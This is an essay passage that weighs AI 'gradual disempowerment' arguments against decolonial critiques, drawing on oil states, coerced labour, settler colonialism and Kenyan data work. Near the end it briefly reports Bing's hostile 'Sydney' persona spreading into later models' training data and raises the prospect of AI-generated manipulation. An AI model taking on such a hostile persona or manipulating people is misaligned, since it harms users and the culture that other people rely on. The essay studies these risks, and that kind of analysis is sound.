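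The timing of oil's effect on politics is the most useful finding for the safety argument. Oil had little visible effect while foreign companies took the profits, and a larger one after governments began taking them. This is what we would expect if the argument is right, since a government can ignore its taxpayers only if it receives the money itself. But it also means the oil analogy fits mainly the governments that can tax large AI companies, above all those of the United States and China. If AI replaced Kenyan workers, Kenya's government would lose their taxes and might get very little in return. This is an inference from studies of oil, none of which concerns AI.

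The evidence is also more reassuring for democracies than for dictatorships. Andersen and Ross cite research finding that oil keeps dictatorships in place but has no effect, on average, on countries that are already democratic. Masi and Ricciuti's *Oil discoveries and democracy* similarly found that relatively democratic countries avoided the harm when they discovered oil. Swenson and Schmoll's *Ballots over Barrels* concludes that oil has not fundamentally transformed politics in Guyana, which recently made a very large discovery. A safety writer can reply that oil removes only a government's need for taxpayers. Norway's government still needs Norwegian soldiers, judges and tax inspectors, and there is no evidence yet of what happens to a democracy that could do without them as well.

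### Well treated without being needed

Some people in oil states do well even though their governments hardly need them. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar oil and gas wealth per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under one autocrat for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that rulers with oil money pay for welfare when they fear a revolt. Oman's sultan had taken power in 1970 during a rebellion in the south.

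So Omanis had leverage over their ruler that did not depend on their taxes. Drago and Laine doubt that such leverage would survive AI-run surveillance and armed drones. They may be right, but the example still shows that economic need is only one reason rulers look after people.

Qatar is harder to reconcile with the safety argument's premise that being economically needed protects people. Foreigners do most of the work there, and until 2020 most of them could not change jobs without their employer's permission. Qatari citizens receive generous benefits, even though the economy needs the foreigners more. However, an employer can send a foreign worker home and hire another, while the ruling family depends on its citizens' loyalty and cannot replace them so easily.

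### Needed and coerced

From 1573 to 1812, Spain made more than 200 Indigenous communities in what are now Peru and Bolivia send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines. The system was called the mita. In *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010), the economist Melissa Dell compared districts just inside the mita's boundary with similar districts just outside. She found that households inside now consume about 25% less, and their children are about six percentage points more likely to have stunted growth.

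Part of Dell's explanation is that Spain discouraged large private estates inside the boundary because landowners would have competed with the mines for workers. Landowners outside the boundary also exploited their workers, but had secure property and enough influence to get roads built. Districts inside the boundary still have fewer roads and more subsistence farmers. Spain's need for these communities' labour therefore harmed them both through the work itself and through the measures that stopped anyone else from employing them.

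Being economically needed gave enslaved people in Jamaica little protection. Ships brought roughly a million enslaved Africans to the island. Traders sold some of them on to other colonies, but even so, only about 310,000 enslaved people were alive in Jamaica when Britain abolished slavery in 1834. Planters needed workers, but for much of the eighteenth century they found it cheaper to buy new captives than to keep people healthy enough to raise children, so they did not need any particular worker to live long. The system eventually ended, as Kulveit and colleagues would expect, but it lasted for generations, and its end owed much to rebellions and to campaigners in Britain.

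### When scarce labour brings freedom and when it brings force

The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people in the mid-fourteenth century, so landlords everywhere needed the survivors more. Serfdom declined in Western Europe, but landlords in much of Eastern Europe later imposed heavier forced labour. Some historians thought the scarcity of workers had freed the serfs, while the economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that scarce labour leads to serfdom because free workers would be expensive.

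Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, built a model in which either can happen. An employer decides how much to spend on force, such as guards, friendly courts or confiscating workers' identity papers, and then offers a worker a contract. If she refuses, she gets *ū* − *g*, where *ū* is the value of her best alternative and *g* is the harm the employer does to her before she escapes. The contract has to be worth at least that much to her, so by threatening another $10 of harm, the employer can offer her $10 less.

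The employer saves more money by using force when the worker is productive, because he rewards her only when her work succeeds. If a threat lets him cut her reward by $10, he saves $5 on average when she succeeds half the time, and $8 when she works harder and succeeds 80% of the time. Anything that makes her effort more valuable, such as a higher price for his crop, therefore leads him to use more force. In this model a worker loses by joining a more productive employer, whereas in an ordinary labour market she usually gains.

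Employers use less force when a worker has better alternatives. Those alternatives make it more expensive to get hard work out of her, so the employer settles for less effort and gains less by threatening her. A shortage of workers can raise both the price of what they produce and the wages they could earn elsewhere. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that force increases if the shortage raises the price by more than it improves the workers' alternatives.

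A worker's alternatives are also worth less when other employers use force. If a worker who escapes has a probability γ of ending up with another employer who uses the average amount of force, *G*, the value of her alternatives falls by *G* × γ/(1 − γ). The loss equals *G* when the probability is 50% and four times *G* when it is 80%.

A simple example, which leaves out effort, shows why the ability to refuse is important. A woman's work is worth $100 a week to a landlord. She could live on her own plot, which would yield $40 a week, but the landlord can threaten her with harm that she would pay $30 to avoid, so he needs to give her only $10. Then a plague kills many of her neighbours, and her work becomes worth $150. If a nearby town now offers runaways $90, leaving would be worth $60 to her after the $30 harm, so the landlord has to pay her that much. If there is no town and he hires more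 guards, who raise the harm to $35, he can pay her $5.

| Situation | Value of her work to the landlord | Her alternative | Harm if she refuses | What she gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the plague | $100 | $40 | $30 | $10 |
| After the plague, with a town that hires runaways | $150 | $90 | $30 | $60 |
| After the plague, with no town and more guards | $150 | $40 | $35 | $5 |
| A machine does her work and she keeps her plot | $0 | $40 | $0 | $40 |
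| A machine does her work and the landlord takes her plot | $0 | $0 | – | $0 |

The landlord needs the worker equally in both plague cases, but she gets twelve times as much when she can leave for the town. When a machine replaces her and she keeps her plot, she is four times better off than before the plague, because the landlord no longer has any reason to threaten her. This supports the decolonial critics, since a coerced worker can benefit from no longer being needed.

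The example also supports the safety writers. The landlord would never pay her more than her work is worth. With the right to strike, she and her neighbours could push their pay up towards $150 after the plague, but a strike would gain them nothing after the machine arrives. Whether she keeps her $40 then depends on whether anyone stops the landlord from taking the plot.

### Evidence from estates and courts

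In *Contagious coercion*, Raster (2023) tested the effect of scarce labour in Estonia, where German-speaking nobles owned most of the land and Estonian serfs worked it. He collected thousands of contracts that recorded how many days of unpaid work serfs owed in return for their plots. Plagues struck in 1605–6, 1657 and 1710–12, and the last cut the population from about 400,000 to 170,000. Neighbouring estates suffered very different losses for no apparent reason, so Raster could compare them almost as if he had run an experiment.

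Survivors owed more work on estates that had lost more people. After the last plague, the several households that usually shared a *haken* of land, roughly six hectares, owed on average about 27 days of work a week between them. Where an estate's losses were one standard deviation larger, they owed about two more days a week. The figure rises to about five when Raster uses recorded plague deaths to isolate the effect of the disease. The earliest plague had a much smaller effect. As the model predicts, serfs did worse where they had fewer alternatives. The nobles controlled access to the towns and helped each other recover runaways.

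After Estonia abolished serfdom in 1816–19, people could move, although landlords could still demand labour as rent. Those who moved went to estates that demanded, on average, 2.28 fewer days of labour a week per haken (a unit of land). The landlords' need for workers had not protected these families under serfdom, but it began to help them modestly once they had the right to leave.

Employers have often tried to make it harder for workers to leave. *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages*, by Dippel, Greif and Trefler, studies 14 sugar islands in the British West Indies from the end of slavery in 1838 until 1913. Planters lobbied the government to evict and jail former slaves who farmed land without a title, because a family with a farm could turn down plantation work. In Britain, it was a crime until 1875 for a worker to break an employment contract. *Between Free and Forced Labor*, from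 the Institute for New Economic Thinking, describes research by Suresh Naidu and Noam Yuchtman on these laws. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite Naidu and Yuchtman's evidence that coercion responded to employers' demand for labour, as the model predicts.

### When settlers wanted only the land

In the last row of the table, the landlord wants the woman's land and has no use for her. The Australian historian Patrick Wolfe argued that this was the basic situation in settler colonies such as Australia and the United States. His *Settler Colonialism and the Elimination of the Native* (2006) argues that settlers came to stay and wanted territory, so the people who lived there were in the way. Settlers killed or expelled them, confined them to reserves, or took their children away to assimilate them into settler society. Wolfe saw all of these as ways to remove a people with a prior claim to the land.

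He supported this by contrasting how Americans classified Black and Indigenous people. Slaveholders profited when the number of enslaved people grew, and under American rules any African ancestry could make a person Black. By contrast, each non-Indigenous ancestor weakened a person's claim to be Indigenous, so the number of people with rights to land tended to shrink.

The settler colonies Wolfe describes are the closest historical match for what safety writers fear, which is that organisations run by AI will have no use for people but will want the land and energy they live on. Wolfe did not write about AI, so the comparison is an inference. It is also limited, because settlers set out to take the land, whereas in gradual disempowerment people may lose it through ordinary purchases and rising prices.

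The history of the Great Lakes region supports the safety argument better than Tilly's Europe does. Historian Richard White's *The Middle Ground* (1991) describes how French and British officials needed Native nations as fur traders and military allies, and for over a century had to deal with them partly on Native terms. These nations could refuse European terms because they had weapons and could take their furs and warriors to a rival empire. After the War of 1812, Britain no longer supported them, and the Americans did not need them. In 1830, Congress passed the Indian Removal Act, under which the government pushed tens of thousands of Native people west of the Mississippi.

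The historian Robin Kelley has objected that Wolfe's account fits South Africa badly, because settlers there wanted both land and labour. The Natives Land Act of 1913 restricted Black South Africans, most of the population, to about 7% of the country's land. This gave white farmers more land. It also lowered the value of refusing work, in the labour model's terms, because it left many Black families with no way to live except by working for white employers.

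### What would settle the disagreement

Cases in which employers stopped needing a group of workers test the safety argument's premise most directly. Two such cases from the 1960s ended very differently.

On cattle stations in northern Australia, Aboriginal families lived on land that settlers had taken from them and worked for rations or very low pay. In 1966, a tribunal ruled that Aboriginal stockmen should receive equal wages from the end of 1968. Many station owners dismissed their workers and made whole communities leave their homes. Helicopters and fences were also reducing the need for stockmen. Their need for work had kept these families in a bad arrangement, but many were worse off when it ended.

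In the American South, cotton planters had long used debt, violence and control of local politics to keep Black farm workers' wages low. The economic historians Lee Alston and Joseph Ferrie argue that the planters' representatives in Congress also blocked federal welfare programmes that would have made workers less dependent on planters. Mechanical harvesters replaced most cotton pickers in the 1950s and 1960s. The planters then had less reason to oppose welfare, and in the 1960s Congress expanded it and protected Black Southerners' right to vote. Displaced workers suffered badly, but millions of Black Southerners had already moved to northern cities, where they could earn more and vote.

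Two cases cannot establish a rule, but they suggest that the effect of no longer being needed depends on people's other options and support. Black Southerners could move elsewhere and had the support of a national movement, while Aboriginal families on the stations had few other jobs available and, at that time, no legal title to the land. The best historical test of the safety premise would be a study of many such cases that measured people's alternatives before employers stopped needing them. The results might apply less well to AI, because in both cases other employers and governments still needed human workers.

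The safety premise that being economically needed protects people holds in a narrower form. People who can refuse to work, pay taxes or fight have power that they would lose if nobody needed them to do these things. A nurse in Toronto has much more of this power than a serf in Estonia had. The critics are right that being needed has never been enough to protect people, and that employers have used force on people because they needed them. But people will not necessarily be safe once employers need them less, and Wolfe's account gives the critics their own reason to worry about that.

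Future evidence could come from government budgets. If AI companies begin to supply a large share of a democracy's revenue, researchers could check whether its spending on schools and health falls compared with similar countries, much as Andersen and Ross compared countries with and without oil. A fall would support Drago and Laine. If spending did not fall even as the state automated its police and civil service, that would be strong evidence against their view, because laws and votes would be protecting people whom the state no longer needed.

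## Are poorer countries being exploited by AI or made unnecessary?

Dependency theorists and writers on data colonialism assume that AI companies need the labour, data and minerals of poorer countries. On their account, a data labeller in Nairobi earns too little but can still bargain, because the company would lose something if she stopped work. A country that supplies data or minerals can bargain for the same reason. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over the labeller's work, in which case she would lose both her wage and her bargaining power. A law that raised her pay would give the company another reason to switch to software.

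If AI companies depend on cheap labour in poorer countries, they should use at least as much of it as they grow, but if AI is replacing that labour, they should use less. A client may also move its work from one poor country to another, which can look like replacement. People in Nairobi lose their jobs in both cases, but a client that moves its work still depends on cheap labour. Researchers collected most of the evidence for other purposes, so using it to choose between these predictions is an inference.

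### Pay and contracts in data work

In *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2025) found no official count of the Africans who moderate content or annotate data, so they searched company websites with the help of the African Content Moderators Union. They identified 17 firms that sell these services, mainly to clients in North America and Europe. Ten of the firms currently operate in Africa, across 43 of its 55 countries. Some firms describe their work only as "call centre services", which makes the industry hard to measure.

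The same researchers surveyed 81 workers, mostly in Kenya. Of the 58 who answered a question about pay, 47 chose a bracket of $500 a month or less, while average earnings in Kenya are $590. (The paper's text gives 42, but its brackets add up to 47.) Of the 63 who answered a question about problems at work, 56 complained of low pay and 52 said they feared reprisals if they spoke up. The results are good evidence about Sama but weak evidence about Africa as a whole, because the union sent the survey through its own network, most respondents had already lost their jobs, and more than half had worked for Sama.

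Some of the contracts support the complaints. European data protection law can cover a company's African workers if it moves their data into or out of Europe. For *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026), Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues helped five workers in Kenya and Nigeria use that law to demand their files from Sama and from Teleperformance, a French outsourcing firm. One Teleperformance worker was told at hiring that the job was translation, had a contract for customer service, and actually moderated content. Sama renewed one worker's contract for a single week. Its confidentiality agreements lasted five years after a worker left and were broad enough to cover working hours and tasks, which workers need to discuss when they form a union. Five workers are too few to show what is typical, but the evidence comes from the companies' own documents, which they cannot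 easily dispute.

American content moderators earn far more than Kenyan ones. In *I've Seen Enough* (2025), 11 of the 19 American moderators sampled made at least $90,000 a year. Former Facebook moderators in Kenya said they had earned 60,000 shillings, or $414, a month, according to ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*. That is about an eighteenth of $90,000 a year, but prices in Kenya are roughly a third of American prices, so the American pay could buy about six times as much. The comparison is rough because the American sample is tiny and two-fifths of it worked directly for a large technology company.

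The best evidence in favour of these jobs is a randomised trial described in J-PAL's *The Impact of Tech-Training and Job Referrals for Youth in Kenya*. In 2017, researchers working with Sama took 1,115 low-income young people in Nairobi who had applied for the firm's digital training. They gave 548 the training and a referral for a job at Sama, 286 the training alone, and 281 neither. Two and a half years later, those with a referral earned 37% more a month than those with neither. They also worked about a fifth more hours, so more than half of the gain came from working more and the rest from higher hourly pay.

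The trial is evidence against any claim that data work made the people who did it poorer, but it doesn't show that they received a fair share of what the work was worth to Sama's clients. The group that received only training is more relevant to the safety argument, because they learned the same skills but had no buyer for them, and they earned no more than people without any training.

Wayan Vota, who writes about technology and development, recommended online piecework in 2011 as a way out of poverty for young people. The Rockefeller Foundation pledged nearly $100 million to a similar idea in 2013. Vota (2026) points out in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* that the trial ran while Sama was hiring for a large contract. People who left Sama in those years did well on average, but they left one at a time. No one has measured what happens when 1,108 people with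 the same skills start looking for work in the same month.

### What the workers have been able to withhold

In 2019, Daniel Motaung led an attempt to unionise Sama's Facebook moderators. According to Vota, Sama wrote in his dismissal letter that he had put its relationship with Facebook at great risk. Sama says it fired him for bullying and coercing colleagues. If the risk was real, the moderators had some power, because their protest could hurt their employer. But they could hurt Sama far more easily than Facebook, which could hire another contractor.

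Motaung and more than 180 other former moderators sued Meta as well as Sama. Their allegations include human trafficking, unfair dismissal and union busting, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). Meta argued that Kenyan courts could not hear the claims because it had no base in the country and did not employ the moderators directly. In the larger case, a labour judge disagreed and called Meta the moderators' "true employer", partly because they had used Facebook's software, according to the legal site Conflict of Laws. The Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that the moderators could sue Meta in Kenya. In April 2026, the labour court ruled in favour of 187 of them, according to Ground News' *Kenya* (2026). That ruling may not have settled whether any of them will be paid, because the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks such cases, had described the court's earlier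 postponement as a delay before trial.

Sama may not be able to pay damages in any case. *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in November that the firm was winding down and liquidating its assets. The "true employer" ruling matters a great deal because Meta can afford damages. The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, is calling for compensation for the workers and stricter rules for outsourcing firms, according to *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026).

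It is still unclear why Meta dropped Sama. Meta told the BBC that Sama did not meet its standards, according to MyJoyOnline. Sama rejects this, and a Kenyan workers' organisation says Meta was punishing staff for talking to journalists about its smart glasses. Neither explanation involves automation. Sama's country head called the change normal for the industry, in which "client programs evolve", according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026).

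Scale AI, an American data company, also pulled out of Kenya and Nigeria without warning its workers or paying them, according to a report that Tighanimine and colleagues cite. The Guardian reported in April 2025 that a contractor was moderating Meta's content in Ghana, and that moderators there were preparing lawsuits of their own.

The Kenyan evidence so far mostly concerns workers whom a client can replace with other workers, as an employer in Qatar can replace a builder. Unions can resist this by organizing across borders. In April 2025, moderators' unions from countries including Kenya, Ghana, Turkey and the Philippines formed a global alliance, which would make it harder for a company to escape a dispute in Nairobi by moving the work to Accra. Such an alliance would help moderators much less if companies replaced them with software.

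### Minerals, electricity and water

Countries that own minerals have had more success at withholding supply. The Democratic Republic of Congo mines about three-quarters of the world's cobalt. In February 2025, its government suspended exports because the price had collapsed, and in October it replaced the ban with quotas. The price more than doubled that year. A labellers' union would struggle to do the same, because companies can start labelling in another country within weeks but can't move a cobalt deposit.

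However, most cobalt goes into batteries for cars and phones, and AI accounts for a small part of the demand. AI equipment also needs copper and tantalum, but so do power grids and ordinary electronics. A country's total mineral exports therefore show that the core depends on the periphery, but not how much AI adds to that dependence.

AI's electricity use is mostly in richer countries and China. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and that the United States, China and Europe accounted for 85% of that. A single data centre can still put a heavy burden on the place that hosts it. In 2024, a Chilean environmental court partly revoked Google's permit for one in Santiago because of its likely effect on the city's groundwater, and Google gave up its water-cooled design. Residents had leverage because Google wanted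 that site, but a company can usually find another.

None of this guarantees much to a country's people. In the worst case Lechuga López and Lara describe, the Global South remains relevant mainly for its land and natural resources, which companies may extract with very little local participation. A government could then become richer and more powerful from minerals while its citizens lost their bargaining power over it. Something similar happened in some oil states after they took control of their oil profits.

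### Are the jobs disappearing?

Employment figures from the large outsourcing countries do not yet show AI replacing workers. The Philippine industry employed about 1.8 million people in 2024 and was still growing in November 2026. The trade association Nasscom estimated that India's technology and outsourcing sector had about 5.8 million workers in March 2025, about 126,000 more than a year earlier, an increase of only about 2%. In July 2025, Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest IT company, announced about 12,000 job cuts, which its chief executive blamed on mismatched skills rather than AI. Kenya has no comparable figures for data work, so the evidence there is mainly individual contracts that ended.

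Growing employment is weaker evidence than it looks that AI isn't replacing workers. Suppose 1,000 people review posts for a platform, and the number of posts then grows fivefold. If AI handles 70% of them, the platform needs 1,500 reviewers, and AI appears to have created jobs. If AI handles 90%, the platform needs only 500. People's share of the work falls throughout, but employment rises at first and then drops suddenly.

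Estimates of how many jobs AI could affect seem to conflict with the safety argument, at least for the poorest countries. In 2024, the International Monetary Fund estimated that AI could affect 60% of jobs in advanced economies, 40% in emerging ones and 26% in low-income countries. These figures include jobs in which AI makes workers more productive. In 2023, the International Labour Organization estimated automation separately. It found that generative AI could automate occupations that provide 5.5% of employment in high-income countries but only 0.4% in low-income ones, where more people do work that a language model mostly can't, such as farm labour and street trading.

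A low national estimate can hide a large risk to a country's exports. Outsourcing provides less than 4% of Philippine jobs, but its revenue, which comes from abroad, equals about 8% of GDP. The estimates are also based on judgements about which tasks AI could perform, so they do not predict layoffs. Researchers made those judgements before agents could carry out long projects by themselves.

The Remote Labor Index is more direct because it uses projects that clients had bought. Mazeika and colleagues collected 240 of them, including animation, architecture, product design and data analysis. Between October 2025 and November 2026, the best agent's success rate rose from 2.5% to 41.3%. Anthropic reported the higher figure for Claude Fable 5.2, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored only about 21%.

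An agent can take work from freelancers even if it fails most of the time. Suppose a client would pay a freelancer a fee *F*. Trying an agent first costs *a*, including the client's time to check the result, and the agent succeeds with probability *p*. If it fails, the client hires the freelancer, so the expected cost is *a* + (1 − *p*)*F*. Trying the agent first therefore saves money on average whenever *a* is less than *pF*. For a $200 project, the attempt and the checking had to cost less than $5 in October 2025 to be worthwhile. At the newer success rate, they can cost up to $82.60. At that rate, a client who tries an agent first on every such project would still hire freelancers for 59% of them.

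The calculation leaves out delay and assumes that the client can recognise bad work. It also holds the number of projects fixed, although cheaper work might lead clients to order more. The index excluded jobs that need a lot of discussion with the client, and it doesn't show which countries lose contracts. But it covers the kind of skilled online work that a labeller might hope to move up to. The donors who backed Sama saw data work as a first step towards better jobs, and AI may be removing those jobs while the data work remains.

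### The invisibility hypothesis

Lechuga López and Lara base their warning about informal workers on "economic invisibility". People are economically invisible when the systems that decide on credit, insurance, contracts and public programmes cannot reliably observe or check their identity, transactions, output or risk. A "machine-legible" person, by contrast, has a stable identity and standardised records. The invisibility hypothesis is that as AI takes over more of these decisions, it will favour legible people and shut out much of the Global South, especially informal workers and small producers.

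A woman who sells tomatoes for cash at a Nairobi market might be refused a loan because the lender's AI system relies on sales records and she has none. Without the loan, she can't buy the cold store she needs to meet a supermarket's standards. She therefore never gets the contract and invoices that would have given her a record, so the next system to assess her has no sales records to use either. This can happen even though no robot does her job and her customers still want her tomatoes.

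Under the International Labour Organization's method for estimating exposure, she would count as safe from automation, but under the hypothesis she is among the people most at risk. The difference affects most workers in Kenya, where informal work made up 83.6% of employment in 2018, according to J-PAL. Office staff are in the opposite position, because AI can easily read their work and may therefore replace them early.

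Lechuga López and Lara describe two other futures besides their worst case. In the best one, cheap expert advice, teaching and medical diagnosis make a person's birthplace unimportant. In the middle one, which they find most plausible, informal economies carry on but gradually lose their connections to credit, insurance and supply chains, with no single identifiable break.

The paper offers an argument but no new data. Banks refused loans to market traders long before AI, so the hypothesis needs evidence that AI makes these refusals more common or harder to overcome. Kenya's history suggests that the opposite can happen. Since 2012, the mobile loan service M-Shwari has used phone and mobile-money records to lend small sums to people whom banks had ignored. Newer AI could also use evidence such as photographs of a trader's stall and voice messages in Swahili. The hypothesis is more convincing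 for large contracts and insurance, where a buyer may insist on audited records even if AI can interpret other evidence.

It is also in tension with the theory of data colonialism. Couldry and Mejias worry about companies that turn people's lives into data, while Lechuga López and Lara worry about people who have too little data to be noticed. M-Shwari's borrowers got credit by letting a lender look through their phone records. A trader could reasonably want both to be visible to a lender and to have a say in what else the lender does with the information, but neither theory alone supports both demands.

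### Exploitation followed by replacement

Data workers help train the tools that may replace them. This makes their low pay look worse than an ordinary unfair wage, because they get no share of any later savings. Their bargaining power is also greatest while the company still lacks good enough examples, and it shrinks with each batch they complete.

Michael Geoffrey Asia's second job shows how small the gap can be between being exploited and being made unnecessary. Koebler reports that after labelling pornography for eight hours a day in Kenya, Asia worked as the person behind AI sex bots, chatting to lonely people under whatever persona an algorithm assigned him. A better chatbot would make him unnecessary. Asia is now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, which wants higher pay, mental health care and an end to harsh confidentiality agreements. All three would help workers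 now, but they depend on somebody continuing to buy the work.

The sequence is not inevitable. Developers may keep needing people to judge new kinds of output, perhaps in languages for which they have little data. They may also need fewer but more specialised workers, such as doctors and programmers, so that data work would continue but people like Grace would lose their jobs. And if the invisibility hypothesis is right, many informal workers will lose access to credit and contracts without ever having worked for an AI company.

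Several measurements could help to tell the possibilities apart:

| What to measure | Clients still exploit cheap labour | Clients move the work to another poor country | AI replaces the workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data workers in all supplier countries together | Steady or rising | Steady, with falls in one country and rises in another | Falling while the AI industry grows |
| Human hours per million posts or labels | Roughly steady | Roughly steady | Falling quickly |
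| What follows a strike or a higher minimum wage | Pay rises and most jobs stay | Jobs reappear abroad | Jobs disappear everywhere |

The second measurement is the most useful because it would fall before employment did. But a fall wouldn't necessarily threaten jobs, since better software can also make each worker faster. People would lose out only if the measurement kept falling faster than the volume of work rose. To test the invisibility hypothesis, researchers could compare how informal traders' access to loans changes after a lender adopts AI with how it changes for similar traders at lenders that have not adopted it.

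Meta and its competitors hold most of the figures for the table, because they pay the outsourcing firms and know how much of the work their own software does. Pidoux and colleagues had to rely on websites and workers' memories just to list the firms. Until a regulator or a court obtains the companies' figures, a labeller whose contract ends often won't be able to find out whether her work went to someone in Accra or to a model she helped train.

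## Whose losses count, and whose culture is displaced?

A data labeller who is replaced by a machine may lose a badly paid job. How much she has lost depends partly on how well the world economy served her before, and decolonial critiques and disempowerment arguments start from different views of that. Kulveit and colleagues rely on their claim that today's institutions are "fairly aligned" with what people want, which does not settle whether those institutions are just.

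Their coffee example describes the trade from the buyer's side, and they concede in a footnote that it has problems. Prebisch described the trade from the side of the growers, who had seen the benefits of better farming go largely abroad.

A market responds to people's wants in proportion to their money. If a woman in Toronto can spend $100 a day and a labeller in Nairobi can spend $8, sellers have about twelve times as much reason to please the woman in Toronto. An economy can therefore serve most humans rather badly even when it responds very well to human spending. Kulveit and colleagues' definition of alignment covers what humans want "individually or collectively", but it includes no rule for combining different people's wants.

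Decolonial critics would answer that these institutions never served most people. This is inferred from their other work, since no critic seems to have put it to Kulveit's group directly. Taken literally, the claim is too strong, because life expectancy in Africa has risen from under 40 years in 1950 to over 60 today. Most of that rise came after independence, which both critics and safety writers could cite as a sign that people do better when they govern themselves.

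A milder version of the answer is harder to dismiss. The labeller does have something to lose, but a programme that preserves people's present influence would keep hers very low, and she has reason to want more.

### Extraction as an existential risk

Singh and Vale go much further in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, a guest essay for the AI Now Institute. They argue that people in the Global South already face risks "of equivalent magnitude and moral significance" to those that writers on superintelligence predict. They borrow a point from Liu, Lauta and Maas, three scholars of catastrophic risk, who argue that a disaster depends on people's exposure and vulnerability as well as on the hazard. Losing a thousand call-centre jobs to a chatbot is a setback in a country with generous unemployment insurance, but it may leave families unable to buy food in a country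 without it.

This is a sensible way to think about risk, but the essay's evidence falls well short of showing harms of "equivalent magnitude". Singh and Vale cite civilian deaths from drone strikes in the Middle East and the Horn of Africa, though people piloted most of those drones and chose the targets. They also cite a 2021 forecast that bots might soon handle 35% of call-centre contacts, up from less than 10% before the pandemic, but the Philippine outsourcing industry was still adding jobs five years later. Their other examples are mining and electronic waste. The world produced a record 62 million tonnes of electronic waste in 2022, according to figures in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, but that was 82% more than in 2010, so most of the problem predates the AI boom. These harms are serious and AI may worsen all of them, but none comes close to destroying the population of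 a whole region.

Singh and Vale's better argument uses Bostrom's categories. His list of existential catastrophes includes "flawed realisation", in which humanity attains very advanced technology but in a way that is dismal and beyond repair. They propose that this should include a world that escapes hostile superintelligence, or even builds a friendly one, but in doing so causes ecological collapse and widespread misery among vulnerable people. Safety writers can't reject this by definition, but Singh and Vale still have to show that the misery would be beyond repair.

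Singh and Vale also complain that researchers prefer catastrophes that are sudden, easy to picture and flattering to human ingenuity. That described much writing about superintelligence fairly, but it fits gradual disempowerment poorly, because Kulveit and colleagues describe the kind of slow, cumulative harm that Singh and Vale say researchers neglect.

### Permanent for whom?

No safety writer seems to have answered the essay, so the safety reply also has to be inferred. Safety writers would presumably say that a permanent loss for everyone differs in kind from a grave loss that people can still reverse. In Kulveit and colleagues' view, people could outlast even murderous states, but nobody could repair a loss of influence that was "global and permanent".

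In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit gave the standard argument for treating such a loss differently. He compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though most people think the reverse. His reason was that survivors of the first war could rebuild, and their descendants might live for millions of years.

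Suppose one programme will certainly save a million people in poor countries, and another will lower the chance of human extinction by one in 10,000. With 8.3 billion people alive, the second saves 830,000 of them on average, so the first is better if only living people count. If the second lowers the chance by two in 10,000 instead, it saves more people than the first. If future generations count fully, the second is better even with a far smaller reduction. A critic can therefore reject the safety writers' priorities without denying that extinction would be worse than poverty, by doubting that anyone knows the probabilities or by giving less weight to people who may never exist.

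The reply is weakest where it assumes that present losses are reversible. British settlers destroyed most of Aboriginal society in Tasmania within a few decades of arriving in 1803, and the last fluent speaker of a Tasmanian language died in 1905. Aboriginal Tasmanians have since reconstructed a language from written records and recordings, but they can't recover words that nobody recorded. The people who spoke the original languages never recovered from this destruction, although humanity as a whole did.

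Kulveit and colleagues think it would be "an enormous loss of human potential" if people could no longer direct the economy, even if nobody's standard of living fell below today's. If losing influence is that bad for people who live comfortably, then having very little of it must already be bad for people who are poor. The two cases still differ in scale and permanence, but a safety writer who accepts the premise has a reason to care about the labeller's lack of influence now, as well as about a future in which everyone lacks it.

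### Western culture or machine culture

Decolonial critics and safety writers also differ on whose culture they expect AI to displace. The critics fear that systems built mostly in the United States will spread Western habits of thought and expression. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI will replace people of every background as the makers of culture. The printing press copied ideas, but people still had to write them and want to read them. If AI systems came to do the writing and reading, the ideas that spread best would be those that the systems could easily understand and transmit.

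Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, an emotional and sometimes hostile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company, behaves similarly after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues say the harm was small, but they regard Sydney as an early case of a cultural pattern that survives because machines reproduce it easily.

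They also expect speed to be a problem. Societies learned to recognise spam and online radicalisation only slowly, and AI might produce new kinds of manipulation faster than people could learn to resist them.

Kulveit and colleagues illustrate a milder future with the example of the Indigenous peoples of North America. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate traditional work, spread cultural knowledge online and build stronger ties between nations. Yet these cultures remain marginal in the states around them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that all human culture could end up in this position, livelier than ever but with little influence over the direction of the wider culture.

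The comparison leaves out how Indigenous cultures became marginal. Canada banned the potlatch, a ceremonial feast of the Pacific Northwest, from 1885 to 1951, and both Canada and the United States put Indigenous children in boarding schools that punished them for speaking their own languages. Governments did this deliberately, after taking most of the land, and nothing about the ceremonies themselves caused their decline.

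This omission matters because the safety account holds that competition between communities used to weed out harmful customs. But communities also failed because their neighbours had guns or carried smallpox, and customs that had served them well for centuries disappeared too. Competition between groups therefore favoured power at least as much as welfare. A critic could conclude that the safeguard whose loss the paper regrets was often conquest.

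The same history also gives some support to the safety argument. Much of the revival happened after Indigenous people and their supporters persuaded legislators to change the law. That worked because people still wrote the laws and ran the schools.

### What happens when people write with AI

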